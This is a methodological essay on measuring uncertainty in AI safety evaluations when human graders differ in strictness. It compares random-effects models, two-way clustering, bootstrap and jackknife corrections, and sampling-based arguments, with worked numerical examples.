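Some evidence suggests that clear definitions can help graders agree. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of false and overconfident answers from language models, two of the researchers each scored about half the responses and both scored a shared set of 600. When they sorted 359 of the shared responses by how certain they sounded, kappa was at first only 0.498. It rose to 1.0 after they re-read the written definitions and scored the responses again. For factual correctness, which they judged against an answer key, they agreed on 92.5% of 120 responses. The study's conclusions stayed the same when the analysis used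 the other researcher's labels for the shared set.

This is encouraging but limited, because sorting answers by words such as "might" and "definitely" is easier to standardise than deciding whether advice to a suicidal person is harmful. The two researchers also knew when they rescored that their first attempts had disagreed. OpenAI has detailed guides to good and bad responses in sensitive conversations. Its clinicians still disagreed with each other on roughly a quarter of their judgements, although it is unclear from the announcement whether they used those guides.

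The reply is more convincing for small trials. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) summarises an Anthropic experiment on whether an AI model helps people plan to acquire a bioweapon. Groups of eight to ten participants had up to two days to draft a plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. The summary does not give the number of graders. With so few plans, differences between participants are likely to matter more than modest differences in the graders' strictness. If three people had graded ten plans, with the same variances as in the fifteen-grader example, the true standard error would be only about 13% larger than the usual one.

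For evaluations with hundreds of responses, the agreement rates that evaluators usually publish can't show that the grader variance is small enough to ignore. For yes-or-no ratings, the chance that two randomly chosen graders disagree about a response is twice the sum of the noise variance and the grader variance. In the fifteen-grader example this is 2 × (0.09 + 0.01), or 20%. Those graders agree 80% of the time, more often than OpenAI's clinicians did, but the usual standard error is two and a half times too small. If the noise variance were 0.10 and the grader variance zero, the graders would also agree 80% of the time, but the usual standard error would be correct.

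A high agreement rate limits the grader variance, which can't exceed half the rate of disagreement. But the fifteen graders would have to agree on more than 99.9% of responses for that limit alone to guarantee that the true standard error was within 10% of the usual one. Evaluators who want to defend the common approach need to know how much the graders' unsafe rates differ when they judge the same responses.

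## The view that each grader's effect should be modelled

Some statisticians would estimate the grader variance instead of arguing about whether it is small. They add an effect for each grader to a model of the scores, estimate how much those effects vary, and include that variance in the standard error. The grader variance of 0.01 in the fifteen-grader example was assumed, but a fitted model can estimate it from real data.

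### The multiple membership model

The multiple membership model writes the earlier breakdown of a score in symbols:

score of response i = β + Σ w_ij u_j + e_i

Here β is the overall average, u_j is the effect of grader j, w_ij is that grader's weight, and e_i combines the response effect with the noise. The model treats each u_j as a random effect, meaning a draw from a distribution whose variance is estimated. In the version Leckie describes, the u's come from a normal distribution with variance σ_u² and the e's from another with variance σ_e². The analyst estimates β and the two variances together, and the standard error of β then includes the grader term.

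The weights are simple when a score is a plain average. Researchers in other fields have to choose the weights, and Leckie suggests trying several schemes to see whether the results change. Rosche instead estimates the weights of political parties in coalition governments from the data. In his model, a party's weight can depend on its characteristics, such as how united it is, and the weights within each government add up to one. In a three-party coalition with one unusually divided party, the estimated weights were 0.46 for that party and 0.27 for each of the others. A safety evaluation might need estimated weights if graders agree on a verdict in discussion and a senior grader's opinion counts for more.

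The idea came from education research. Leckie reports that Hill and Goldstein used membership weights in 1998 for pupils whose school was missing from the records. Each pupil had attended only one school, so the weights were the probabilities that the pupil had attended each of several local schools. Browne, Goldstein and Rasbash set out a notation in 2001 for models that combine multiple membership with other groupings, for example when pupils have several teachers and are also grouped by neighbourhood.

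The model assumes that graders' effects add up in proportion to the weights, stay the same from one response to the next, and are independent of each other and of which responses each grader receives. Some of these assumptions are doubtful for safety grading, where graders tire and may specialise in certain harms.

Analysts can fit the model by maximum likelihood or Bayesian estimation. Maximum likelihood finds the values of β and the variances that make the observed scores most probable. Bayesian estimation starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values are plausible before the data are seen, and updates it with the scores. Rosche prefers the Bayesian method partly because its final interval reflects uncertainty about the variances, whereas likelihood estimation treats the estimated variances as known.

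### Governments that share parties

Rosche's study of coalition governments is the most detailed recent test of what happens when analysts ignore multiple membership. He took the real pattern of 628 governments, 312 parties and 29 countries and simulated an outcome for each government. The outcome depended on one measured characteristic at each level (party, government and country), each with a true coefficient of 1, and on random effects at all three levels. He varied the standard deviation of the party effects from 0 to 8 and generated 1,000 datasets for each setting.

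He then analysed the data with his own model and with ordinary regressions without party or country effects. The table shows how often the ordinary regressions' 95% intervals contained the true coefficient.

| Standard error used | Party and country characteristics | Government characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | about 40% | about 60% |
| Clustered by country | about 90% | about 90% |

If the estimates roughly follow a bell curve, the standard error is about a quarter of its proper size at 40% coverage and about 16% too small at 90% coverage. Rosche's model estimated the coefficients accurately, and the ordinary regressions' estimates varied more than twice as much from one dataset to the next.

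Part of the shortfall at 40% and 60% must come from treating governments in the same country as unrelated. The ordinary regressions ignored the country effects as well as the party effects, and the intervals were too short even when the party effects were small.

The 90% figure comes from clustering by country, not by party. Parties rarely operate in more than one country, so clustering by country already allows for almost all the correlation that shared parties create. But the method needs many clusters to work well, and Rosche had 29. In further simulations, the bias disappeared with 200 or more countries, while adding governments did little to reduce it. The remaining shortfall is therefore largely due to having too few clusters, and doesn't show that clustered standard errors fail in principle when groups overlap.

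Safety evaluations usually have nothing that corresponds to a country. If fifteen graders are assigned at random to 1,000 responses, every response is connected to every other through some chain of shared graders. The only cluster that contains all the correlations is the whole evaluation, and an analyst can't estimate variation between clusters from one cluster. (Other corrections avoid this difficulty without modelling the graders.)

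Rosche also applied the model to real data on how long governments last, to test whether coalitions break up sooner when their parties depend more on members' contributions for money. The ordinary model gave a coefficient of −0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to −0.11. With party and country effects, the coefficient was −0.37 and the interval was 75% wider, from −0.62 to −0.13. Both analyses support the conclusion that this dependence shortens a government's life.

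The true coefficient is unknown, so we can't tell from this comparison which interval is right. But it does show that the choice of model can matter in a real dataset, even though parties account for only 14% of the variation in survival and countries for 12%. The deviance information criterion, a common measure of fit that penalises complexity, was slightly lower (better) for the ordinary model, at 3,844 compared with 3,878, so an analyst who relied on it would have left out the party effects.

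### Evidence about an average

Rosche's coverage figures concern coefficients, such as the effect of party funding, whereas a safety evaluation usually reports an average, which is the intercept in a regression with no predictors. Kim, Jeong and Hong (2021), in *The Impact of Ignoring a Crossed Factor in Cross-Classified Multilevel Modeling*, measured how ignoring a grouping affects the intercept's standard error. They simulated people who each belonged to two crossed groupings, as pupils belong to a school and a neighbourhood. One analysis modelled both groupings and the other left one out, much as a typical evaluation models prompts but not graders.

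The simulations covered 144 combinations of settings with 500 datasets each. There were 30 or 50 groups of each kind, with an average of 20 or 40 people per group, and each grouping contributed 5% or 15% of the total variance. Leaving out one grouping made the intercept's standard error 10% to 35% too small, and 22% too small on average. With both groupings in the model, it was 4% too small on average. A 95% interval contains the true value about 87% of the time when the standard error is 22% too small, and about 80% of the time when it is 35% too small.

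The intercept in this study is the expected outcome when the models' three predictors are all zero, so it is not exactly an average. But the error grew with the size of the groups and with their share of the variance, which fits the arithmetic for graders. In the fifteen-grader example, where each grader supplies 200 ratings, the usual standard error is about 60% too small.

*Consequences of Misspecifying Levels of Variance in Cross-Classified Longitudinal Data Structures* (Gilbert, Petscher and colleagues, 2016) cites a similar comparison from real data, Raudenbush and Bryk's analysis of pupils who changed classrooms every year. The intercept's standard error was 2.51 when the model left out classrooms and 4.00 when it included them. If the larger figure is right, the smaller one is 37% too low.

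### Wrong variances and wrong standard errors

Much of the older research on multiple membership is about a different question, namely whether analysts correctly estimate how much schools or teachers matter. Leckie summarises a 2012 study by Chung and Beretvas as showing that when lower-level units belong to several groups, assigning each unit to just one makes the groups look less important than they are. *The impact of ignoring multiple-membership data structures* describes a simulation of pupils who change schools. Ignoring the earlier schools made the estimated variance between schools too small and the estimated variance between pupils too large, and understated the effect of a school characteristic.

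Those results concern variance components, the estimated amounts of variation from each source. They don't by themselves show that a standard error is too small. Leckie (2013) treats the two problems separately in *Module 13*. If an analyst assigns pupils only to their first teacher, the model attributes too little variation to teachers. It also typically understates the standard errors for teacher characteristics, which makes false positives more likely.

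A variance component can be estimated too low or too high, depending on the mistake in the model. Assigning a pupil who attended several schools to only one of them understates the variance between schools. Leaving out an entire crossed grouping inflates the variance of the grouping that remains, by 34% on average in simulations by Kim and colleagues. Gilbert and colleagues cite a larger case from Meyers and Beretvas, in which the variance attributed to high schools fell from 15.98 to 8.37 when the model included pupils' middle schools.

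Both kinds of error would occur if an evaluator assigned each response to only one of its graders. In the fifteen-grader example, two responses assigned to grader A each include A's effect with a weight of one third, so it adds only 1/9 of the grader variance to their covariance. Responses assigned to different people also share some graders, which makes the groups look even more alike. The model would therefore estimate less than a ninth of the true grader variance and give a standard error of about 0.013, only slightly above the usual formula's 0.011 and far below the true value of 0.028.

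### Scores and single ratings

An evaluator can fit a model to the averaged scores or, using the cross-classified layout, to the individual ratings. The individual ratings provide much more evidence about the graders, because the evaluator can compare how different graders rated the same response.

In the fifteen-grader example, averaging the ratings loses much of the information about each grader's strictness. If the evaluators assign graders at random, they can use the individual ratings to estimate each grader's strictness, relative to the rest of the panel, with a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. With the averaged scores, the standard error is about 8 points, even though the file still records who graded what. The graders' true effects have a standard deviation of ten points, so the averaged scores give only a rough estimate of who is strict.

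Modelling individual ratings can also make the headline rate more precise. In the earlier example, three of the fifteen graders supplied half of the ratings, which raised the true standard error of the plain average from 0.028 to 0.034. A model can compare those three with the others on responses that both groups graded, and then give all fifteen roughly equal influence on the estimated average. This would reduce the standard error to about 0.029.

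Ratings of 0 or 1 need a further adjustment, because the noise in them can't follow a bell curve. A logit model applies the sum of the effects to the log-odds of an "unsafe" rating, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. CRAN's *bml*, the software package for Rosche's model, supports such ratings. To report an unsafe rate, the analyst has to average the predicted probabilities over responses and graders, because the intercept alone doesn't give that rate. If the intercept corresponds to 20% and the response effects have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, the average unsafe rate is about 30%.

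### When every response has the same graders

In a fully crossed design, averaged scores contain no information about grader variance. Suppose A, B and C rate every response. Each score is then

score of response i = β + (u_A + u_B + u_C)/3 + e_i

The term in brackets is the same for every response. Analysis of the scores can therefore estimate the sum of β and the panel's average strictness, but it cannot separate the two, however many responses there are.

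Software may still print an estimate of the grader variance, but the estimate won't be evidence about the graders. Maximum likelihood will set the variance to zero because the scores contain no sign of it, and the standard error will be the usual one. A Bayesian analysis will more or less return the prior, so the width of the interval will depend on what the analyst assumed.

Individual ratings from the same design do contain that evidence. Suppose the three graders judge the same 100 responses, and A rates 18% of them unsafe, B 23% and C 34%. The average is 25%, and the three rates have a variance of 0.0067. Some of this comes from noise in individual ratings. With a noise variance of 0.09, as in the earlier examples, noise accounts for 0.09/100 = 0.0009, which leaves 0.0058 as the estimated grader variance. With a response variance of 0.09, the standard error is

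√(0.09/100 + 0.09/300 + 0.0058/3) = 0.056

An analyst with only the averaged scores would report a standard error of about 0.035. An evaluator with a fully crossed design can let outsiders make this correction by publishing each grader's ratings, or just each grader's unsafe rate.

### Priors with few graders

Individual ratings don't solve the problem of a small panel. The grader variance describes differences between graders, so the number of graders limits how well it can be estimated. Suppose the graders judge so many responses that their effects are known almost exactly, and those effects have a standard deviation of ten percentage points within the panel. The standard 95% interval for the standard deviation in the whole grader pool would be as follows.

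| Graders | Interval for the pool's standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 5.7 to 37 points |
| 15 | 7.3 to 16 points |
| 150 | 9.0 to 11 points |

Four graders are too few to tell whether the pool's members differ modestly or hardly agree at all. An analyst who ignores this uncertainty and uses the estimate of ten points would report a margin of ten points either way on the headline rate. If the graders' effects follow a bell curve, intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 86% of the time instead of 95%.

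A Bayesian analysis allows for this uncertainty, but the prior largely determines the result. Every row of the next table uses the same ratings from the same four graders, and only the prior for the pool's standard deviation changes. The first two priors are half-normal distributions, which give the most weight to values near zero.

| Prior for the pool's standard deviation | 95% margin on the headline rate |
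|---|---|
| 5% chance that it exceeds 10 points | 9 points either way |
| 5% chance that it exceeds 40 points | 16 points either way |
| Almost flat | 26 points either way |

The widest margin is nearly three times the narrowest. Rosche used a very wide prior for his party effects and found that other choices made no noticeable difference, but he had 312 parties. On scores from 0 to 1, the same prior would be almost flat and would give the last row of the table. It would put much of its weight on impossible values, because the standard deviation of unsafe rates between 0 and 1 can't exceed 50 points.

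A sensible prior could come from earlier evaluations where many people graded similar responses under similar rules. The interval would then depend on the new graders resembling the old ones, an assumption the evaluator can at least explain and defend. An evaluator with four graders could also reasonably report the interval under two or three priors, so that readers can see how much of its width comes from the ratings.

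### AI evaluations that model their graders

A few AI evaluations already use models of this kind. One is Google's *LearnLM* (2024), which compares AI tutors. Educators role-played students in 49 scenarios, and other experts then assessed the conversations. The study collected 10,192 assessments of 2,360 conversations, with about three experts for each pair of conversations. More than 220 experts took part, so each supplied fewer than fifty assessments on average.

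The analysts fitted Bayesian regressions with random effects for expert and scenario. Google explains that experts assessed each system several times, and that treating those assessments as independent would have overstated the certainty of the results. The regressions used half-Cauchy priors for the standard deviations, which allow large values more readily than half-normal priors do. The choice of prior should matter little with so many experts. A smaller study of medical teaching in the same report had only nine physician assessors, so a prior for differences between them could have a visible effect.

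The model may still leave out some correlation between assessments. It has random effects for experts and scenarios but not for individual conversations, even though several experts read the same conversations. If one conversation went unusually badly, all its assessments would be worse, and a scenario effect would capture only part of this.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to grades for documents. Sixteen graders scored, from 0 to 3, how thoroughly developers and outside researchers had reported on seven kinds of social impact, such as bias and environmental harm. The main analysis left out grader effects. As a check, the researchers added them, and then also added effects for the individual items that two graders had scored. Developers' own reports were still less detailed than outside ones.

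For reporting on sensitive content, the estimated standard deviation on the log-odds scale was 1.50 for item effects and 0.31 for annotator effects. Much of the disagreement was therefore about particular items, not because some annotators were stricter throughout. But the 95% interval for the annotator figure ran from 0.02 to 0.84, so even with sixteen annotators it was unclear whether strictness varied hardly at all or quite a lot.

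A prior can largely determine an estimate when the data carry little information about it, as happened in the same study. Reuel and colleagues estimated the gap between developers' reports and outside reports in each category under two sets of priors. For sensitive content, they had 282 assessments of developers' reporting and 1,388 of outside reporting. The interval for the gap ran from −4.27 to −3.59 under the main priors and from −4.18 to −3.52 under the tighter ones, a negligible change. For the labour of data workers and content moderators, they had 186 assessments of developers' reporting and none of outside reporting. The interval ran from −3.14 to 2.44 under the main priors and from −0.99 to 0.97 under the tighter ones, so it became almost two thirds narrower without any new data. The estimated grader variance would depend on the prior in the same way if an analyst fitted the model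 to averaged scores from a fully crossed design.

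## The view that dependence can be allowed for without a model

Fitting a model requires assuming a distribution for the grader effects and, with few graders, choosing a prior. Many economists and political scientists avoid both steps by deciding only which observations might be correlated, then using the residuals to estimate how much those correlations add to the variance. For a headline rate, a residual is an observation minus the overall average. Clustering on prompts already works this way, and the method can be extended to graders.

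The approach is routine in economics. Xu and Yap (2024), in *Clustering with Potential Multidimensionality*, examined 133 empirical articles in the *American Economic Review* from 2021 and 2022. They found that 70% used clustered standard errors and that twelve clustered in two ways at once.

### Two-way clustering of single ratings

Each rating belongs to one response and one grader. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, let two observations be correlated if they share a group of either kind. (This is a different Miller from the one who wrote about language-model evaluations.) Applied to ratings, their formula is

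two-way variance = variance clustered by response + variance clustered by grader − variance clustered by both

The last term is the overlap, the pairs of ratings that share both a response and a grader. The first two terms both include these pairs, so the analyst subtracts them once. If no grader rates the same response twice, the overlap consists of each rating paired with itself.

In a small example of the calculation, three graders judge the same four responses. Grader A flags all four as unsafe, while B and C flag only the second.

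| Response | A | B | C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

Six of the twelve ratings are "unsafe", so the mean is 0.5 and every residual is either +0.5 or −0.5. To cluster by response, we add up the residuals for each response, square the totals, add the squares, and divide by 12², or 144. The other two terms use the same steps with different groups.

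| Grouping | Totals of the residuals | Sum of squares | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| By response | −0.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 3 | 0.0208 |
| By grader | 2, −1, −1 | 6 | 0.0417 |
| Overlap (each rating alone) | six of 0.5, six of −0.5 | 3 | 0.0208 |

Clustering by response alone gives a standard error of √0.0208, or 0.144. The two-way variance is (3 + 6 − 3)/144 = 0.0417, which gives a standard error of 0.204. The increase comes from grader A, whose four residuals all have the same sign.

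Cameron and colleagues tested the method on the earnings of about 1.36 million American women, from 50 states over 21 years. They invented laws at random, so any apparent effect on earnings was a false alarm. A correct test at the 5% level would have found an effect 5% of the time. Without clustering, the test found one 93% of the time. With one-way clustering the rate was still more than 17%, and with two-way clustering it was 8.9%.

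### A version for averaged scores

Two-way clustering can't be applied directly to averaged scores, because a score belongs to several graders at once. Political scientists have a similar difficulty with data on pairs of countries. Trade between the US and the UK may be correlated with trade between the US and France, since anything that affects American trade affects both. Aronow, Samii and Assenova (2013), in *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data*, handle this by adding up the products of residuals over all pairs of observations that have a member in common. For scores, the corresponding estimator is

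variance = (1/n²) × sum of (score i − mean) × (score j − mean)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of responses i and j that share at least one grader, including each response paired with itself. The analyst needs to know who graded what, but not how strict anyone was.

*Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (Carlson, Incerti and Aronow, 2021) uses the correction to reanalyse studies of country pairs that the journal *International Organization* published over six years. The published standard errors were on average about half the size of the corrected ones, although 67% of the statistically significant findings remained significant.

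The estimator fails on the four-response dataset, where it gives a standard error of exactly zero. The scores have residuals of −1/6, 1/2, −1/6 and −1/6. Every response has the same three graders, so the estimator adds up the products of every possible pair of residuals. That total equals the square of the sum of the residuals, which is zero because residuals from a mean always sum to zero.

The same arithmetic causes a milder problem when graders overlap only partly. Since the products over all pairs sum to zero, the estimator is positive only if it leaves some pairs out. If the graders do equal work, its average value is the true variance times the share of pairs it leaves out. In the example with 1,000 responses and fifteen graders, 48% of pairs have no grader in common, so the estimator gives about 48% of the true variance on average. This corresponds to a standard error of 0.0195 instead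 of 0.028.

Two-way clustering of the individual ratings does much better. Only about 7% of pairs of ratings share a grader or a response, so the formula recovers about 93% of the variance, and a standard adjustment for the number of graders recovers nearly all of the rest. Analysts who have the individual ratings should therefore use them.

The miniature evaluation with six responses and four graders shows the same contrast. The usual formula gives a standard error of 17 percentage points. The shared-grader estimator gives a smaller one, 14 points, because only three of the fifteen pairs of responses share no grader. Two-way clustering of the twelve ratings gives 22 points.

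This bias matters less for political scientists, who usually have more countries than evaluators have graders. Aronow and colleagues simulated pairs drawn from 20, 50, 100 and 150 units, and concluded that their estimator is quite reliable with about 50 to 100 units. The estimator also assumes that observations with no member in common are uncorrelated. Carlson and colleagues warn that it still understates the uncertainty if such observations are correlated, for example when one alliance influences another that has none of the same members.

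### Resampling graders as well as responses

A bootstrap estimates a standard error by resampling the data many times. Each time, the analyst draws observations at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all, and recalculates the headline rate. The standard deviation of these rates is the estimated standard error. To include variation between graders, the analyst has to resample graders as well as responses.

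Owen calls the usual way of doing this the pigeonhole bootstrap. In each round, the analyst separately draws a set of responses and a set of graders, then keeps the ratings those graders gave those responses. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) illustrates how to count repeats with an example in which people respond to words. If a person is drawn twice and a word three times, each record of that person responding to that word appears six times. Combinations missing from the original data are also missing from the resampled data.

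A drawn grader keeps the same strictness throughout the artificial dataset. In the four-response example, A has a 1 in 27 chance of being drawn three times, which makes the unsafe rate 100%. If A isn't drawn at all, the rate depends only on B and C, who flagged one response in four. With many rounds, the standard error settles at 0.257.

The analyst might instead draw three new graders separately within each response. Grader A might then come up three times for response 1 and not at all for response 3, so strict and lenient draws largely cancel out across responses. This removes the dependence between responses, and the standard error falls to 0.186. The method understates the standard error more in a large evaluation. In the fifteen-grader example, it gives about 0.012, when the true value is 0.028. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through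 Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, compared the two kinds of resampling on safety ratings and found that fresh draws within each response made differences between models look more significant.

The pigeonhole bootstrap instead makes the standard error slightly too large. As Owen and Eckles explain, McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for crossed data. Owen shows that the pigeonhole version overestimates the variance, and that the excess is roughly twice the variance a naive bootstrap of single ratings would give. For the fifteen graders, his approximation gives a standard error of 0.030, about 8% too large. The analyst could subtract the excess, but this can make the estimated variance negative. Owen suggests it may be better to accept a slightly wide interval. The method's main advantage is that it works for very uneven data and doesn't require grader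 effects to have equal variances.

### When the estimated variance is negative

Two-way clustering can also produce a negative variance estimate, because it adds a term for responses to a term for graders and then subtracts their overlap. Suppose two graders judge the same two responses, and A flags only the first while B flags only the second. The residuals sum to zero for each response and for each grader, so the response and grader terms are both zero. The overlap is 4 × 0.25/16, or 0.0625, so the estimated variance is −0.0625.

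Negative variance estimates are uncommon in larger datasets. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering*, simulated data with 15 groups of one kind and 12 of the other. When the errors had no correlation within groups, 2.6% of the variance estimates were negative. With 30 and 24 groups, 0.24% were negative, and the share fell sharply as the correlation increased. A negative estimate is therefore most likely when graders hardly differ, although a small positive estimate can be just as misleading.

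Some software replaces a negative variance with zero, which doesn't help with a single headline rate because its standard error would then be zero. MacKinnon and colleagues instead calculate three standard errors (clustered by the first grouping, by the second, and two-way) and use the largest. This rule also protects against two-way estimates that are positive but implausibly small. It doesn't help in the example with two graders and two responses, where both one-way standard errors are zero.

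Another option is not to subtract the overlap. The variance estimate can then never be negative, but it is about twice the correct value when ratings are independent, so the standard error is about 41% too large. Xu and Yap show that the estimate with subtraction can be too small in some studies of a finite population, though it is safe if effects within the same group are positively correlated. They also find that the estimate without subtraction is often larger than necessary, and propose an estimator that lies between the two.

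### Few graders and unequal workloads

All these methods need many graders as well as many responses. In one set of simulations by Cameron and colleagues, with ten groups of each kind, a nominal 95% interval contained the true value about 87% of the time. Increasing one kind to 100 groups while keeping ten of the other raised coverage only to about 91%. These intervals already used the usual correction for few groups, which replaces the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from Student's t distribution. The degrees of freedom are the smaller number of groups minus one.

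The problem is worse when groups are very unequal. A group that dominates the data pulls the estimate towards itself, which makes its residuals too small. A formula based on residuals then understates the variance where accuracy matters most.

The jackknife reduces this problem by leaving out one group at a time and measuring how much the estimate changes. In the four-response dataset, the unsafe rate is 0.25 without A and 0.625 without B or without C. The squared differences from 0.5 add up to 0.094, and multiplying by (3 − 1)/3 gives a variance of 0.0625 for clustering by grader. MacKinnon and colleagues calculate a jackknife variance for each grouping and for the overlap, then add and subtract them as before.

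They tested the method on Canadian earnings data from 12 years and 10 provinces, where the smallest province had 163 observations and the largest 6,554. They generated 100,000 artificial minimum-wage histories with no true effect on earnings. They found a significant effect in 24.3% of these histories with conventional two-way clustering, 6.5% with the jackknife, and 5.7% when they also used the largest of the three standard errors. Coverage therefore rose from about 76% to 94%. For the real minimum wage, the p-value rose from 0.014 to 0.081, so the effect on earnings was no longer significant.

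Hansen (2025), in *Jackknife Standard Errors for Clustered Regression*, proves a stronger result for data with only one kind of group. His version of the jackknife never underestimates the variance on average, however unequal the groups are. If the errors are normally distributed, an interval of 1.96 jackknife standard errors on either side of the estimate covers the true value at least 70% of the time, while the conventional method has no such minimum.

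His simulations show how much unequal groups matter. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for a regression slope when both the predictor and the errors are normally distributed.

| Groups | Equal sizes, conventional | Equal sizes, jackknife | Unequal sizes, conventional | Unequal sizes, jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91% | 96% | 75% | 97% |
| 12 | 92% | 95% | 67% | 96% |
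| 40 | 94% | 95% | 54% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 95% | 46% | 97% |

When group sizes were unequal, adding groups made coverage with conventional standard errors worse, presumably because a few large groups still dominated. Of the designs with six equal groups, the hardest had a very skewed predictor and uneven errors. Coverage in that design was 57% with conventional standard errors and 89% with the jackknife. Hansen raised the jackknife's coverage to 93% by also adjusting the t distribution to suit the data.

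These numbers are for regression coefficients, and an evaluator shouldn't expect such large gains for a headline rate. If every grader does the same amount of work, the jackknife by grader gives exactly the conventional formula's variance times G/(G − 1), where G is the number of graders. In the four-response dataset, 0.0417 × 3/2 is also 0.0625.

The two methods differ when workloads are unequal. In the earlier panel, one experienced grader supplies a third of the ratings and fourteen others share the rest. The conventional formula underestimates the part of the standard error that comes from grader effects by about 20% on average, even after the adjustment for fifteen graders, while the jackknife overestimates it by about 1%. There is little reason not to use the jackknife for a simple average, since it only requires recalculating the average leaving out one grader at a time.

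### Pools of 5, 15 and 50 graders

The next table shows these methods applied to 1,000 responses with three ratings each. The variances are the same as in the fifteen-grader example, and each grader gets an equal share of the ratings, assigned at random. The second and third columns show how much of the true variance each estimator recovers on average, before any adjustment for having few graders. The last column uses the true standard error and the t multiplier.

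| Graders | Two-way, single ratings | Shared-grader, averaged scores | t multiplier | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 0% | 2.78 | 12.8 points |
| 15 | 93% | 48% | 2.14 | 6.0 points |
| 50 | 98% | 83% | 2.01 | 3.6 points |

The usual formula would give a margin of about 2.2 points in all three cases.

With five graders, any two responses with three graders each must share at least one, so the estimator for averaged scores always gives zero. Two-way clustering still works on the individual ratings, but its standard error is based on only five people and would typically be off by about a third. The t multiplier of 2.78 allows for this if the workloads are equal and the grader effects are roughly normal. If one grader does most of the grading, 2.78 is too small, and the jackknife can't supply the missing information about how graders differ. The evaluator would do better to recruit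 more graders or use evidence about grader variance from elsewhere.

Fifteen graders are enough for a usable interval if the analyst combines the two-way jackknife with the t multiplier. MacKinnon and colleagues obtained coverage close to the nominal 95% with 15 and 12 groups, even when group sizes varied greatly. The estimated standard error would still typically be off by about a fifth, so two equally careful evaluations could report noticeably different margins of error.

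With 50 graders who do similar amounts of work, the choice between the conventional formula and the jackknife hardly matters. Hansen's results for 40 and 100 groups show that the jackknife is still needed with a large pool if workloads are very unequal. The estimator for averaged scores gives a standard error about 9% too small even with 50 graders.

### Teams that never mix

The calculation is much simpler if graders work in separate teams and each response goes to one team. All the correlation from shared graders then lies within teams, so the analyst can use ordinary clustering by team. Two-way clustering is unnecessary because each response, and each grader, belongs to only one team. Cameron and colleagues give the general rule that when smaller groups fit inside larger ones, it is enough to cluster on the larger ones. (Rosche's clustering by country relied on the same idea.)

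Clustering by team also works on averaged scores if the file records which team graded each response. It allows for any pattern of correlation within a team, including correlation from standards the members developed together, which the sum of their individual effects would not capture.

The disadvantage is that there are fewer teams than graders. If the fifteen graders form five teams of three, the true standard error in the example is still 0.028, but the t multiplier rises from 2.14 to 2.78, so the margin grows from 6.0 to 7.8 points. With only two teams, the multiplier would be 12.7 and the interval would be almost useless.

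*When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon, 2026) recommends comparing several methods when there are few clusters. Simulations favour the jackknife with a t distribution over conventional standard errors. Resampling whole clusters often performs poorly, especially when the clusters differ in size. The wild cluster bootstrap often works better. It keeps every cluster and usually creates artificial data by randomly reversing the signs of all the residuals in a cluster together. But five teams allow only 32 (2⁵) combinations of signs, so this method can't make up for a lack of teams either.

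All these methods are invalid if different clusters are correlated. MacKinnon describes the absence of such correlation as the crucial assumption. If a grader from one team regularly covers for another team, the analyst has to treat the two teams as one cluster or return to two-way clustering of the individual ratings.

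## The view that graders need a correction only if they stand for others

Random-effects models and two-way clustering both treat the graders as a sample from a larger pool. Some economists argue that researchers should check whether this is true before they choose a standard error. If a result describes only the people who did the grading, their strictness isn't a source of error, and correcting for it makes the interval too wide.

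### How the sample was drawn

Economists usually cluster standard errors because people in the same group tend to have similar outcomes. In the 2017 working-paper version of *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues object that this reason would justify clustering wages by age as much as by state. In their view, the choice depends on how the researchers drew the sample and how people came to receive the treatment.

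Suppose a survey estimates average income from a random sample of a country's residents. People in the same state have similar incomes, but a repeat of the survey would draw new people from the same states. Clustering the standard errors by state would make the confidence interval too wide, because it would treat the states as a draw from some larger set. If the survey had instead picked ten states at random and interviewed people only there, clustering would be necessary because a repeat would draw a new set of ten states, even though incomes are equally correlated within states in both surveys.

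The 2017 paper illustrates the drawback with a simulated population of ten million people in 100 groups. A treatment raised the outcome by 1 in half of the groups and lowered it by 1 in the rest, so its average effect was zero. The researchers drew a random 1% of the people 10,000 times. Intervals from ordinary standard errors contained the true effect about as often as they should. Clustered standard errors were more than ten times as large, and their intervals contained the true effect too often.

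The later version, *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022), estimates the relationship between attending college and earnings using data on 2.6 million people from the US census. The ordinary standard error was 0.0012, and the one clustered by state was 0.0269. The data cover every state, so there are no unseen states to allow for. But college attendance varies between states, which justifies some correction, and the paper's formula gives 0.0035.

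The data can show how much groups differ, but information about whether the groups were themselves sampled "must come from outside the sample", as Abadie and colleagues put it. Likewise, ratings can show a grader variance of 0.01, but not whether the fifteen graders represent anyone else.

If the results are meant to apply only to these fifteen graders, who would divide the work equally again in any repetition, the grader term disappears from the variance of the headline rate. In the 1,000-response example, the remaining variance is 0.00009 + 0.00003 = 0.00012, which gives a standard error of 0.011. The usual formula gives almost exactly the same figure, so it is correct for a fixed panel. The larger standard error of 0.028 would be about two and a half times too big.

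### Prompts and graders together

Xu and Yap extend this reasoning to data with two kinds of group. Two-way clustering is justified if the researchers sampled both kinds, if the treatment varies by both, or if they sampled one kind and the treatment varies by the other. An evaluator who draws both prompts and graders from larger pools meets the first condition, but one with a permanent panel draws only prompts and so need only cluster the ratings by response, or by groups of related prompts.

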